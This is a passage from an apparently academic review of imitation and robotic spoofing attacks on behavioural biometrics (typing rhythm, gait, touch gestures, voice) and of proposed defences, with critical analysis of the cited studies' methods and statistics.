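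Thirty people made 360 attacks with this guidance, after the same kind of training as before. Of these, 87% succeeded within three tries and 73% on the first try. The two experiments weren't a controlled comparison, since the groups differed in size and eight people had already practised in the first experiment. But the increase from two successes in 30 to 73% on the first try is too large for these differences to explain.

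The guided imitators copied the victim's timings quite precisely:

| Average error in successful attacks | Augmented reality | Film and beeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hold time | 10 ms | 14 ms |
| Gap between keys | 16 ms | 23 ms |
| Horizontal position | 5 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Vertical position | 10 pixels | 8 pixels |

Augmented reality gave better timing, but people using it were less likely to pass on their first try after training (76%, against 88% with the film). Khan and colleagues suspect that typing while looking through a small window on another phone was awkward. The positions may also have affected the classifier's decisions more than the timings. Either way, imitating one feature more closely did not guarantee more successful attacks.

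These imitators had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. During training, the app showed them whether the actual classifier would accept each attempt, at the same threshold as in the attack. They practised on the same model of phone as the victim's. The marks in the film version came from an app on the victim's phone, so they were perfectly aligned. Khan and colleagues relaxed some other assumptions in the extended study, and report that the attack also works on more complex passwords, against stricter thresholds, and when the attacker pieces together the victim's rhythm from other words containing the same pairs of keys.

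Guidance also didn't work for everyone. Thirteen people tried again, for a reward, to imitate victims they had failed to imitate before, and succeeded in only 7 of 19 attacks.

### Why watching a video did not help

In *WACA*, Acar, Aksu and colleagues (2018) reached a different conclusion about imitation. Their system uses the motion sensors in a smartwatch to authenticate people continuously while they type. It calculates 84 features from the movement and rotation of the wrist and compares them with the user's stored profile.

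In the imitation test, participants watched a 15-second video of one person typing, with the hands, watch and keyboard clearly visible. They could watch it several times before trying to type the same way. With more than 15 seconds of sensor data, the system accepted the imitators about 4% of the time, no more often than people who weren't imitating anyone.

Acar and colleagues attribute this to the large number of features and the six independent directions of movement. They present it as evidence that their system resists the kind of imitation that defeated ordinary keystroke detectors, and mention Mimesis by name. But their imitators had no tool like Mimesis. They saw how the victim's hands moved but got no feedback on their own attempts, so they couldn't know which features were wrong or whether they were improving. A large number of features is weak protection on its own. In the smartphone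 study, 24 features turned out to depend mostly on six.

Attackers can succeed by observation alone, without feedback, when the important features are easy to see. In *Mimicker*, Khan, Hengartner and Vogel tested three systems that recognise people by how they touch the screen, and found that attackers who had only watched the victim succeeded 84% of the time. Most of the successful attackers had watched for less than two minutes. An observer can see roughly where a finger touches the screen, but can hardly judge from a video how much a wrist's rotation varies.

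The length of the sample probably matters too. Tey's imitators had to reproduce the rhythm of eight characters, which they could rehearse until they knew them by heart. In the cases where imitation failed, the smartwatch system used at least 15 seconds of ordinary text. Over that time, random errors partly average out but the imitator's own habits remain, so the system can use a narrower tolerance without rejecting the real user more often. An imitator with feedback from the watch might learn to change some of those habits, but would have to maintain the change for as long as they used the computer.

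## Walking patterns matched from a collection of imitators

Instead of training an imitator, an attacker can search for a natural match, like the one in the typing experiment. *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (Kumar, Isik and Mohan, 2023) applied this idea to phones that recognise their owner's walk. The attacker searches a collection of recorded walks for the one closest to the victim's, then asks the person who made it to walk that way again. The term "dictionary attack" comes from password cracking, where a dictionary is a list of likely passwords to try.

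### A dictionary of 178 walks

Kumar and colleagues recruited nine people who differed in height, weight, age, waist size and gender, and had them walk on a treadmill. They varied their speed across nine settings from 1.4 to 3.0 miles per hour, and their step length, step width and the way they lifted their thighs across four settings each. Six people walked at 21 variations, one at 20 and two at 16, for a total of 178 patterns of at least 100 steps each.

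The walkers seem to have changed one thing at a time, since 9 + 4 + 4 + 4 is 21. Combining all the settings would give 576 walks per person, so the dictionary probably covers only a small part of what these nine people could do.

Each entry records the imitator as well as the settings, because the same change affects people differently. When one imitator sped up, the number of peaks in one measured signal tended to rise (correlation of 0.70), but for another it tended to fall (−0.75).

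### How a phone recognises a walk

The 55 legitimate users walked up and down a corridor with a phone in their right trouser pocket, then repeated the walk minutes, hours or days later. The first session trained the authenticators and the second tested them. The phone recorded its acceleration, its rotation, the surrounding magnetic field and its orientation. The sensors that produce these readings are called an inertial measurement unit, the IMU of the title.

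The software cuts each recording into windows of eight seconds, with a new window starting every four seconds. Each sensor gives three signals, one per axis, and the software adds a fourth for overall magnitude:

m = √(x² + y² + z²)

The system then summarises each signal with 34 numbers, including its average, its standard deviation, its number of peaks and how often its values fall in each of 16 ranges. That makes 136 features per sensor, and the system keeps the 30 that best separate the user from other people.

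Kumar and colleagues trained 75 models for each user, one for every combination of five types of classifier and 15 sets of sensors. They trained each model on about 22 windows of the user's walking and five from each of the other 54 users. To balance the two groups, they added artificial examples of the user's walking, made by interpolating between real ones.

The impostors in the training data all walked naturally. None took unusually wide steps or lifted their thighs oddly, so the user's acceptance region may include some walks like that, as it included random inputs.

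### The best of 178 tries

The attack depends on finding the closest pattern, but Kumar and colleagues did not test a way to find it. They tried all 178 patterns on every model and reported the one each model accepted most often. The table gives false acceptance rates (FARs) in percent, averaged over users and sets of sensors.

| Classifier | Ordinary impostors | Most successful dictionary entry |
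|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 5 | 53 |
| Multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network | 3 | 56 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 62 |
| Random forest | 9 | 62 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 4 | 64 |
| Average | 6 | 59 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Kumar and colleagues write that the average false acceptance rate (FAR) rose from 6–14% to 32–40%. Those numbers match the half total error rates in their results, which average the FAR with the false rejection rate (FRR). The attack leaves the FRR unchanged, so the half total error rate understates the attack's success.

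Among single sensors, the magnetometer did worst, with a FAR that rose from 13% before the attack to 82% during it. The accelerometer's rose from 5% to 56%. Using all four sensors gave rates only slightly lower than the accelerometer's, at 3% before the attack and 52% during it.

These comparisons exaggerate what the dictionary adds, because the first column averages over all impostors and the second takes the best entry for each model. Suppose a model always accepts three of the 54 other users and never the other 51. Its average FAR is under 6%, but an attacker who could pick one of those three would always get in. A fairer baseline would be the most successful ordinary impostor for each model. Without it, we can't tell whether the unusual walks helped or whether 178 natural walks would have done as well.

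Results also varied greatly between users. With SVMs that used only the accelerometer, the best dictionary entry for each user was accepted more than half the time for 44 of the 55 users, while the other 11 were no easier to impersonate than before. With all four sensors, the number of unaffected users rose to 18. Kumar and colleagues expect a larger dictionary to work against more of these users, which seems likely, though they did not measure how the success rate grew as they added imitators.

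A real attacker would also have to choose an entry in advance, because trying them all at the victim's door would take hours and run into NIST's limit on consecutive failures. The closest pattern may not be the one the model accepts most readily. As with mouse movements, an attacker might do better by training substitute models, here on public walking data, and choosing the entry that most of them accept.

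### Recorded walks instead of repeated ones

The reported rates come from stored recordings, although Kumar and colleagues write that attackers could trigger false acceptances "with real-time physical behavior". The recordings show how people actually walked, so the target patterns are physically possible, unlike some of the computed mouse movements. But nobody had to reproduce a chosen pattern afterwards, so the results don't include any error from imperfect imitation.

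Some evidence suggests that people could repeat these walks. Kumar and colleagues compared histograms of the acceleration signal, using a measure that is 1 when two histograms are identical. Windows recorded with short steps scored 0.863 against other windows with short steps, but 0.711 against normal steps, 0.762 against long ones and 0.665 against the longest. So the settings did produce different patterns, although short steps oddly resembled long steps more than normal ones.

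The matching windows came from different times, but Kumar and colleagues don't describe bringing anyone back on another day to repeat a setting. A histogram also doesn't record the order of the values, so two walks with different rhythms can have the same histogram.

The error rates for legitimate users give a rough idea of how much a walk changes between sessions. An average FAR of 6% and a half total error rate of 10% imply an FRR of about 14%, so the models rejected roughly one window in seven when people repeated their own natural walk. An imitator repeating an unnatural walk would probably do worse. The imitator might also have to walk without the treadmill, which had kept the speed constant and carried markers for step length and width. A thief could bring a stolen phone to the treadmill, but somebody trying to open an office door would have to walk without it.

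Choosing the best of 178 recordings will also sometimes select a pattern that happened to go unusually well, because each pattern supplied only about 18 overlapping windows. A second attempt at that pattern would then tend to be less successful, even from someone who repeats walks accurately.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *One Cycle Attack*, also attacked gait authentication with a varied set of patterns, which they found by clustering. They injected the patterns as data, so this was a direct attack. Until imitators repeat the walks on request, the dictionary results are closer to those of a direct attack than to those of an attack in person.

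### Imitators who could not copy a walk

Live imitators had mostly failed in earlier experiments. Mjaaland (2009), in *Gait Mimicking*, enrolled 50 people in a system with an equal error rate (EER) of 6.2%, then trained seven of them to walk like somebody else. They learned very little, and six of the seven seemed to reach a limit they could not get past, which he called a plateau.

*Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (Kumar, Isik and Phoha, 2020) describes the imitators' training. Six imitators had five sessions of about an hour each, all with the same target. They watched videos of their attempts, saw how far their sensor data was from the target's, and discussed what to change. They began with speed, posture and arm swing, then walked behind the target to match speed and step length, and later worked on details such as the heels, hips and shoulders. They had no feedback in the last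 session. The seventh imitator practised for about 60 hours over six weeks.

The imitators said the hardest part was concentrating on several aspects of the walk at once. They forgot between attempts what they had learned, and felt that too much training made their walk mechanical. In *The Plateau* (2010), Mjaaland reports that imitators could adopt simple details, but their walk was likely to become uneven when they changed several things together. Most of them got worse over time.

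The evidence for a physical limit is weaker than the evidence that training failed. Mjaaland fitted each imitator's results with a curve of the form

Y(i) = β₁ + β₂ e^(β₃/i)

where Y(i) is the distance from the target on attempt i. As i grows, β₃/i approaches zero and the curve levels off at β₁ + β₂. It does this whatever the data, so a good fit cannot by itself show that the person had reached a permanent limit. The seventh imitator's results suggested several plateaus, but with too much uncertainty to draw a conclusion.

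Even if the plateau is real, an attack succeeds when it lies below the system's acceptance threshold, as Mjaaland, Bours and Gligoroski (2011) point out in *Walk the Walk*. Where the plateau lies presumably depends on both the imitator and the victim, but the experiment had only one victim, so it could not show how often a pair's plateau falls below the threshold. A dictionary of walks is in effect a way to search for such pairs.

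Muaaz and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Smartphone-Based Gait Recognition*, used skilled imitators. According to the summary in the dictionary study, five mime artists each watched a victim and rehearsed the walk for ten minutes, then received live feedback comparing their sensor data with the victim's. None succeeded, and the best attempt matched 25% when the system required 50%. The system also discarded 27% of the attempts as outliers, and the imitators produced more irregular steps the more they tried.

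### Feedback on what to change

The treadmill study gave its imitator more specific instructions. It used walks that Kumar, Phoha and Jain had collected for a study in 2015, in which one person imitated 18 users in turn. The imitator first walked at various speeds, step lengths, step widths and thigh lifts, so that the researchers could learn how each change affected five features of his or her acceleration. Training for a particular victim then went as follows:

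1. The attacker obtains the victim's sensor data, for instance through an app that the victim installs for a discount.
2. A program finds the imitator's closest recorded walk and its settings.
3. The program checks each of the five features. A feature passes if more than 70% of the imitator's values fall within the victim's range.
4. If a feature fails, the program looks up which setting affects it most and tells the imitator what to change.
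5. The imitator walks again, and the process repeats until all five features pass together.

For example, if the imitator's signal has too small a range along one axis, and that range increases with walking speed, the imitator is told to walk faster.

After training, the imitator walked three more times for each victim, and Kumar and colleagues submitted recordings of these walks to the authenticators. The results therefore include the imitator's errors in reproducing each victim's walk, though the walks took place shortly after training, presumably on the treadmill. The average FAR rose from 4% with ordinary impostors to 26% with the imitator.

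The classifier that did best in ordinary tests was also the easiest to fool. With all four sensors, k-nearest neighbours accepted 0% of windows from ordinary impostors, rounded to the nearest percent, but 48% of those from the trained imitator.

In the 2015 study, the authenticators used only the accelerometer and the same kinds of features that had guided the imitator. They accepted 38.3% of the windows, according to the later paper's comparison (its text also gives 43.66%). When Kumar and colleagues submitted the same walks to new accelerometer models with features selected separately for each user, acceptance fell to 22.9%. Because the walks were the same, execution error cannot explain the drop. The newer models depended on features that the imitator's training had not targeted.

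They also measured how closely the imitator matched individual features of the victims' walks. For one feature, let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of the victim's and the imitator's values that fall in interval i. The overlap is

BC = Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

which is 0 if the two sets of values never share an interval and 1 if their distributions are the same. The three victims whose results Kumar and colleagues give in detail had median overlaps of 0.63, 0.32 and 0, and their models accepted the imitator 61%, 29% and 0% of the time.

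For the middle victim, the imitator matched the number of peaks along one axis almost perfectly (0.93), but the standard deviations of their signals along that axis did not overlap. The imitator had apparently learned the rhythm of the walk but not its force. A person can adjust rhythm by changing speed and step length, but the force of each step probably depends more on body weight and build.

Physical differences seemed to matter. The training succeeded in fewer than ten rounds for some victims but had not succeeded after forty for others, who differed most from the imitator in height and weight. The dictionary study found no such pattern. Its imitators resembled the most vulnerable users about as much as the least vulnerable ones. Results from one imitator are weak evidence of a general rule, but the dictionary study may have missed one because it compared each user with nine people and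 counted only the best match.

### Why the treadmill worked where other training failed

Kumar and colleagues argue that earlier researchers had wrongly assumed that walks which look alike produce similar sensor readings. Mjaaland's experiment supports them, since some of his imitators looked almost the same as the target but produced readings far from the target's. A phone in a pocket responds to small differences in acceleration that an observer can't see, and it may not register arm movements that an observer would notice.

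This can't be the whole explanation, because Mjaaland's imitators and the mime artists also received feedback based on sensor data. Mjaaland's imitators even found the statistics more useful than the videos. But a distance score only shows people how far off they are, so they have to work out for themselves which part of the walk to change. The treadmill program specified what to change, much as Mimesis did for typing, and the treadmill itself kept the speed steady.

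The authenticators also differed. Mjaaland's system, like Muaaz and Mayrhofer's, compared the shape of the signal step by step using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to align it with another. The systems in the treadmill study used summaries of ten seconds of walking, such as the signal's average, range and number of peaks. Many different signals can have the same values, so an imitator can match the summaries without reproducing each step.

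Kumar and colleagues also tried step-by-step comparison, but left it out of the attack because its error rates on ordinary test data were at least 20%. That is a reasonable objection to using it as an authenticator, but it means the treadmill attack was never tested against the kind of system that earlier imitators had failed to fool. Testing the treadmill walks on such a system, even a poor one, would help to show how much of the attack's success came from better training and how much from an easier test.

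### Possible countermeasures

Both Kumar studies tested combining sensors more thoroughly than any other defence. It helped against strangers but hardly at all against imitation, as these average false acceptance rates (in percent) show.

| | Accelerometer only | All four sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary study, ordinary impostors | 5 | 3 |
| Dictionary study, best entry | 56 | 52 |
| Treadmill study, ordinary impostors | 4 | 2 |
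| Treadmill study, trained imitator | 24 | 24 |

All four sensors sit in the same pocket and respond to the same leg, so a person who matches one probably largely matches the others too. Kumar and colleagues suggest combining a phone with a watch or a ring, which would require an imitator to match arm movements as well, but they did not test this. The *BioMoTouch* results suggest that combining different sources can work, but those results are for touch gestures, not walking.

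A system could also require several accepted windows in a row. The FARs in these studies are for single windows, but Kumar and colleagues mention a car that would open only after five consecutive matches. If windows were independent, an imitator who passed 29% of the time, as one did against the victim discussed above, would have a 0.2% chance of passing any given five in a row. If one match were enough, the same imitator would almost certainly succeed within the 22 windows of a single walk. But requiring five matches would also reject real users more often. A user whose windows pass 89% of the time, about the average in that study, would pass five in a row only 56% of the time. Real windows overlap and people's errors persist, so both the imitator and the user would pass five in a row more often than these estimates suggest.

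Retraining might help more, because the original models never learned to reject deliberately altered walks. In 2022, *iCTGAN* trained gait authenticators on generated samples, but to resist random inputs, which no one has to reproduce by walking. Kumar and colleagues also planned to retrain their models with generated data. They could already have run a first test by adding the walks of six imitators to the training data as impostors and attacking the retrained models with the walks of the other three.

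## Touch gestures repeated by robots, and logins that vary the task

People who imitate a typing rhythm or a walk make slightly different errors on every attempt. A robot that swipes a phone's screen can make nearly the same movement each time, so its attempts should vary much less. But it may make the same error every time, for instance if its artificial finger presses too hard, touches too large an area or moves too slowly.

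Suppose again that a system measures one quantity and accepts anything between −1 and +1, and that the attacker aims for the centre.

| Who makes the copy | Constant error | Standard deviation of the varying error | Copies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 1 | 68% |
| Robot | 1.5 | 0.1 | almost none |
| Robot, after correcting its aim | 0 | 0.1 | almost all |

An attacker could measure the robot's constant error by having it swipe on another phone of the same model, then adjust its aim. This should work well for the start and end of a stroke, but it may not work for every feature. A soft finger spreads out when it presses harder, so the robot may be unable to correct pressure and contact area separately.

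### A Lego robot with a Play-Doh finger

In 2013, Serwadda and Phoha programmed a Lego robot to make chosen strokes on a phone. According to *Forgery-Resistant Touch-based Authentication on Mobile Devices* (Gong, Moazzezi and colleagues, 2016), the attacker only needs the parameters that define a stroke, such as where it starts and stops.

*Robotic Robbery on the Touch Screen* (2016), an extended study, compared two ways of choosing the swipes a robot should imitate. According to Motherboard's *Lego Driven Robot Programmed to Hack Touch Screen Authentication Systems*, 41 people, mostly students, did ordinary tasks on an Android phone while the researchers recorded 28 features of their swipes. In the first attack, the robot, which had a Play-Doh finger, made swipes typical of the whole group. In the second, it copied swipes from data stolen from the victim.

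The researchers tested seven verification algorithms and found that the attacks raised the average false acceptance rate (FAR) up to fivefold. Motherboard reported a FAR of 70% for the algorithm that the first attack affected least, and up to 90% with stolen data. If the 70% is an average over users, a fivefold increase at most means that algorithm already accepted at least 14% of ordinary impostors, so the robot was attacking fairly weak authenticators.

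The first attack needs no information about the victim, because many users' acceptance regions include typical behaviour. Gong and colleagues report that 20% to 40% of users swiped differently enough from the average to resist it. They suggest that a system could check a person's swipes at enrolment and recommend touch authentication only if they are unusual.

Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), in *GANTouch*, tested a similar attack by injecting data. They combined other people's feature values, for instance by averaging each feature, and found that the false acceptance rate rose by an average of 27.5%, presumably meaning percentage points. The resulting values may not describe a swipe that anyone could make. If people swipe in different directions, the average length of their swipes exceeds the distance between their average start and end points. A robot always makes a real swipe,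 so its features are at least consistent with each other.

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that continuous authentication can tolerate fairly high error rates because an attacker has to pass many checks. As with consecutive windows of a walk, this works only if the checks are fairly independent. A robot repeats its errors, so it might pass every check against some users and fail every check against others. A FAR of 70% could then mean that the robot can keep using about 70% of phones indefinitely, which would be consistent with 20% to 40% of users resisting the attack.

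Better robots also reduce the constant error. *On humanoid robots imitating human touch gestures on the smart phone* (2015) describes a humanoid robot that copied a particular user's gestures with high precision and adapted easily to different devices. In tests with data from 26 users, the robot made touch authentication significantly less accurate than ordinary impostors did.

### Changing the screen so that recordings go out of date

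Gong and colleagues assume an attacker who has recorded the victim's strokes, perhaps by lending the victim a phone, and can program a robot to repeat them. Their defence changes how far on-screen content moves for a given stroke. At a horizontal setting of 0.8, an app receives a 1-centimetre horizontal stroke as 0.8 centimetres. The user notices that the page moved less than intended and swipes further. The defence doesn't change the first point of each touch, so taps work as usual.

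The authenticator judges how the finger actually moved, before the distortion. The defender changes the setting so that the user's real strokes change too, and an earlier recording no longer matches the strokes the system checks for. Even a robot that repeats the recording perfectly makes a different stroke from the one the victim would now make.

People adapt to the settings in different ways. Gong and colleagues compare strokes made at vertical settings of 0.8 and 1.2. Two users started their upward strokes in about the same place at both settings but ended them further up at 0.8. A third user moved both the start and the end. An attacker with recordings from only one setting would have to guess how the victim adapts, although stretching the recorded strokes might be a good guess for the first two users. The experiments don't include such an attack.

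The system trains a separate classifier for each setting to accept the user's strokes at that setting. In the training data, it labels both other people's strokes and the user's own strokes from the other settings as impostor examples. The phone then changes the setting at random from time to time and switches to the matching classifier.

The defender here labels genuine behaviour as hostile, an extreme case of the conflict between labels that worried Qin and colleagues. This did little harm because the user is expected to behave differently at each setting. The equal error rate (EER) against other people's strokes from the same setting rose from 6% to 8% for horizontal strokes at the normal setting and fell from 15% to 12% for vertical strokes at 1.2.

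### An attacker with recordings from every setting

Gong and colleagues tested the defence with 25 people who played two picture games on a phone, one with horizontal swipes and one with vertical swipes. The phone switched between five settings, from 0.8 to 1.2, every 30 seconds. The researchers simulated a robot that copies strokes without error by submitting recorded strokes directly to the classifiers.

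The table shows average EERs in percent. The attacker has the victim's strokes from all five settings.

| | Horizontal, other people's strokes | Horizontal, victim's strokes | Vertical, other people's strokes | Vertical, victim's strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting that the attacker knows | 6–11 | 50 | 11–17 | 50 |
| Secret setting for each user, ordinary classifiers | 7 | 44 | 12 | 45 |
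| Setting changes at random, separate classifiers | 4 | 32 | 8 | 33 |

The 50% in the first row follows from the design of the test, which uses the same recordings as both the genuine and the attack strokes. Any classifier therefore gives both the same scores.

In the last row, the attacker has to guess the current setting. One guess in five is right, which gives an EER of 50%. The other four are wrong and give an average of about 27% for horizontal strokes:

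0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 27% ≈ 32%

Adding settings makes an attacker less likely to guess the right one, but it can't bring the average below 27% unless recordings from the wrong setting also become less useful. Neighbouring settings are hard to tell apart. Against the classifier for a horizontal setting of 0.8, strokes recorded at 0.9 gave an EER of 27%, while strokes recorded at 1.2 gave 16%. Adding more settings within the same range would therefore help little, and users might notice a wider range.

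An EER of 32% also means that the system rejects 32% of the real user's strokes. A looser threshold would reject fewer of them but accept more of the recorded ones. So the defence makes an attack with a full set of recordings harder, but the attacker still has a good chance with each stroke.

The classifiers may have distinguished the settings partly by when the strokes were made. Gong and colleagues split the strokes randomly between training and testing, so strokes from the same 30 seconds could end up in both, and people probably hold a phone much the same way for half a minute. But recordings generally became less useful as the difference between settings grew, which suggests that the settings themselves had an effect.

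A robot could also keep repeating strokes from one setting until the phone chose that setting. If the phone chose a new setting for each try, this would take five tries on average, and the robot would succeed within five tries 67% of the time. Gong and colleagues propose asking for a PIN as soon as the strokes look suspicious.

They also exclude robots with cameras, which could work out the setting by comparing how far the finger moves with how far the page moves. They argued in 2016 that such a robot would be hard to get. That assumption looks weak now, since the robot would only have to make that one comparison. It would still need a few strokes to work out the setting, and the system might reject it during those strokes.

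### The cost to the user

After the games, Gong and colleagues asked each person whether they had noticed anything abnormal, and none had noticed the changes. However, people swiped more than twice as often at a setting of 0.8 as at 1.2. They made 0.35 horizontal strokes per second compared with 0.17, and 0.71 vertical strokes per second compared with 0.27. The defence may have made them do extra work without realising it.

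Enrolment also takes longer. For one user whom Gong and colleagues examined, error rates levelled off after about two minutes of horizontal strokes at one setting. Five settings would need about ten minutes, plus time for vertical strokes. The phone can collect the strokes during ordinary use, but the user's touch data would offer less protection in the meantime.

### Would people find touch harder to imitate than typing?

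A human imitator holding the phone sees how far the page moves, just as the user does, and would adapt to a new setting without having to identify it. Random settings are therefore a more obvious obstacle for a robot without a camera than for a person.

Gong and colleagues nevertheless expect people to find touch harder to imitate than typing, because a stroke has about 30 features and changing one point on its path can alter several of them. In a typed password, changing the timing of one key affects only the pairs of keys around it, so an imitator can correct the rhythm one key at a time. The imitator of a stroke would also have to learn how the victim adapts to each setting.

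The first two reasons look weaker after the *Mimicker* experiments, in which watching a victim's touch gestures was usually enough to imitate them. The systems in those experiments did not vary the screen settings, so the third reason may still hold. Someone who had learned a victim's strokes at the normal setting would adapt to a setting of 0.8 in their own way, which might differ from the victim's. Gong and colleagues left tests with trained people to future work.

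### Random vibrations instead of a changing task

*FingerSlid* (Xie, Li and Wang, 2023) randomizes the phone's vibration at each login, so the user doesn't have to adapt. While a finger slides across the screen, a motor vibrates the phone and an accelerometer records how the finger alters the vibration. The effect depends on physical properties of the finger, such as its mass and stiffness.

At each login, the phone adds up to three short bursts of vibration at random times and frequencies. It then checks that the accelerometer picked up each burst within 5 milliseconds of the right time and 5 hertz of the right frequency. Xie and colleagues calculate that there are more than two million combinations, so a recording of an earlier login will almost certainly contain the wrong bursts.

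They recruited 30 users and 10 attackers, and collected at least 500 samples of each of three attacks. In the replay attack, the attackers recorded the vibrations with an accelerometer on the same desk as the victim's phone, then played them back through a motor on top of the phone. The system accepted at most 0.5% of these attempts. Without the random bursts, it accepted only 1.1% when the recording came from 40 centimetres away. At that distance, errors in the recording and playback alone stopped nearly all the attacks. The bursts mattered more when the attacker recorded from closer.

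In the second attack, the attackers controlled the phone's motor and accelerometer. They replaced the old bursts in a recording with new ones they had predicted from earlier logins. About 0.4% of these attempts succeeded, which is unsurprising because random bursts can't be predicted. An attacker with that much control might instead be able to read the phone's command to its motor and learn the correct bursts, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

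In the third, the attackers watched a user and tried to copy the force, path and duration of the slide. The system accepted fewer than 1.3% of these attempts on average. But Xie and colleagues had trained it to ignore those three things, so even a perfect imitation would have helped the attackers little. A harder test would use people with similar fingers, or an artificial finger with the right mass and stiffness.

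### How much the imitators could learn

*BioMoTouch* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an attacker can copy both the finger and its movement. The system checks a 0.8-second thumb press in a marked area of the screen. In the imitation test, eight attackers each watched one victim and then made 100 attempts.

For another test, the researchers made artificial copies of eight people's fingers from sodium alginate and plaster. The copies first had to pass a commercial fingerprint sensor, so a failure against the touch system was not simply due to a poor fingerprint. In the coerced-finger test, an attacker held the phone and pressed the victim's limp finger against it, as if the victim were asleep. The attacker could watch the victim press normally beforehand and could apply any amount of force.

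| Test | Attackers or artificial fingers | Attempts | Preparation described | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, imitation | 10 attackers | at least 500 | watching | under 1.3% |
| *BioMoTouch*, imitation | 8 attackers | 800 | watching | under 0.90% |
| *BioMoTouch*, artificial fingers | 8 fingers | 800 | fingerprint check | under 0.90% |
| *BioMoTouch*, coerced fingers | 8 pairs | 800 | watching | under 0.90% |

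The 800 imitation attempts came from only eight pairs of people, and attempts by the same pair are likely to have similar results. Even if impersonation were easy in 31% of all pairs, eight pairs chosen at random would include none of those about 5% of the time. So the low rate doesn't rule out natural matches like the one in the typing experiment.

Neither study describes giving the imitators a score, an explanation of the features or practice with feedback. The threat model in *BioMoTouch* includes an attacker who repeatedly watches, compares and adjusts, but the paper's description of the experiment mentions only watching and copying. The imitators could see where the victim's thumb landed, but not the pattern the touchscreen recorded or how the motion sensors responded. They were in much the same position as the people who tried to fool the smartwatch system after watching a video.

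Feedback could help attackers a lot here, as it did Tey's typists, even if training only on the legitimate user's samples gives the *BioMoTouch* classifier a small acceptance region. Each press takes less than a second, so the researchers could have shown attackers their scores after every attempt without making the experiment much longer.

Agrawal and colleagues called collecting attacks from trained people or robots tedious and left it for later. Robots could do some of this work, since they can make thousands of presses while researchers vary the force and timing. *Robotic Robbery on the Touch Screen* recommended making robotic attacks part of standard testing. But a system may reject a robot because its finger produces different sensor readings from skin, and a person with practice might still get in.

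## Voices changed by mimicry or by a physical device

The person who imitated other people's walks on a treadmill could match the rhythm of a victim's steps but not their force. Similarly, anyone can speak faster on purpose, but other features of a voice depend on the size and shape of the throat and mouth. Two studies compare a system's predictions with the voices people then produced. In one, amateurs mimicked public figures whose voices a speaker-recognition system had ranked by similarity to their own. In the other, people spoke through tubes that changed the sound of their voices.

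### How a system compares two voices

Speech begins as a buzz from the vocal folds. The throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies, called formants, and weaken others. Formants vary by vowel and by person, so a speaker-recognition system measures how much energy the speech has at different frequencies in each short slice of time. A trained model condenses these measurements into a list of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding. Recordings of the same person should have similar embeddings, even if the words differ.

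To compare two recordings u and v, the system can calculate a log-likelihood ratio:

s = log [ p(u, v | same speaker) / p(u, v | different speakers) ]

The score is about 3 when the two embeddings are 20 times as probable for one speaker as for two, and 0 when they are equally probable either way. The system learns both probabilities from many speakers, so a difference that often occurs between recordings of the same person lowers the score only slightly. The typing detector's scaled distance worked on the same principle.

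In speaker verification, the user claims an identity, and the system scores how well the recording matches that speaker and compares the score with a threshold. In speaker identification, the system looks for the enrolled speaker who best matches the recording.

### Six amateurs and 7,365 public figures

Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019), in *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification*, tested whether an attacker could use one speaker-recognition system to prepare an attack on another. Their attacker starts with the imitator and searches for a suitable victim, rather than searching for an imitator to suit the victim as the gait attacker did.

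Vestman and colleagues report that the attacker's system was an older type with an equal error rate (EER) of 12.84% on a standard test. The system under attack was newer, was trained on different data and had an EER of 3.11%. The attacker never received a score or a decision from it.

Four men and two women, all native Finnish speakers without training in mimicry, acted as attackers. In the first session, each recorded about six minutes of ordinary speech in Finnish and English. The attacker's system compared these recordings with the voices of 7,365 people in VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from YouTube videos. For each attacker, it picked the closest, median and furthest voices, once among 44 Finnish celebrities and once among all the others. Vestman and colleagues added two very famous people of the same sex as the attacker, such as Hillary Clinton for the women.

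Five to six weeks later, the attackers used their own voices to read transcripts of the targets' sentences, without knowing whose words they were. A few days after that, they could listen to the targets as often as they liked before mimicking the same sentences. Comparing these two sessions separates the effect of mimicry from the effect of choosing a similar target.

The table shows how much mimicry changed the average score, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means the attackers moved closer to their targets.

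| | Closest target | Median target | Furthest target | Famous target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's system | −9.7 ± 5.2 | +2.2 ± 4.3 | +5.9 ± 7.1 | −7.2 ± 4.3 |
| System under attack | −5.2 ± 3.9 | +9.2 ± 3.3 | +6.1 ± 4.3 | −0.5 ± 3.8 |

Mimicry made the attackers less similar to the targets they already resembled most. On the system under attack, it made them more similar to the median and furthest targets. Vestman and colleagues say these gains are not statistically significant, but the intervals for both gains exclude zero. They may have compared the separate averages for natural and mimicked speech, which is less sensitive than testing the change itself. However, the intervals are probably too narrow, because sentences from the same six people are not independent.

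The attackers' scores stayed far below those of the targets' own recordings, with or without mimicry. Kinnunen, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2018), in *Can We Use Speaker Recognition Technology to Attack Itself?*, had already concluded from the same experiment that the mimics did not fool the second system.

Choosing a target with a similar voice raised scores more than mimicking the target did. The voices that the attacker's system ranked closest also scored highest on the other system, followed by the median and then the furthest. A larger collection of voices should contain closer matches. The model in *Voice biometrics security* (2020) predicts false acceptance rates of up to 98% when there are 100,000 impostors to choose from, though this is an extrapolation that was not tested with that many people.

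### Why trying harder made some matches worse

Vestman and colleagues suspect that people overact when they imitate someone they know well. That could explain the drop for famous targets on the attacker's system, but it less obviously explains the drop for the closest targets, who included an Austrian politician and a British actress.

Geometry may be part of the reason. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a change unrelated to the target is almost always nearly at right angles to the target's direction. If a mimic's voice starts at distance D from the target and moves one unit in such a direction, the distance becomes about √(D² + 1). A mimic who starts 1 unit away ends up 1.41 units away, or 41% further, while one who starts 5 units away ends up only 2% further. An unrelated change therefore worsens a good match more than a poor one, and a small improvement in the right direction can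 outweigh it only when the target is far away.

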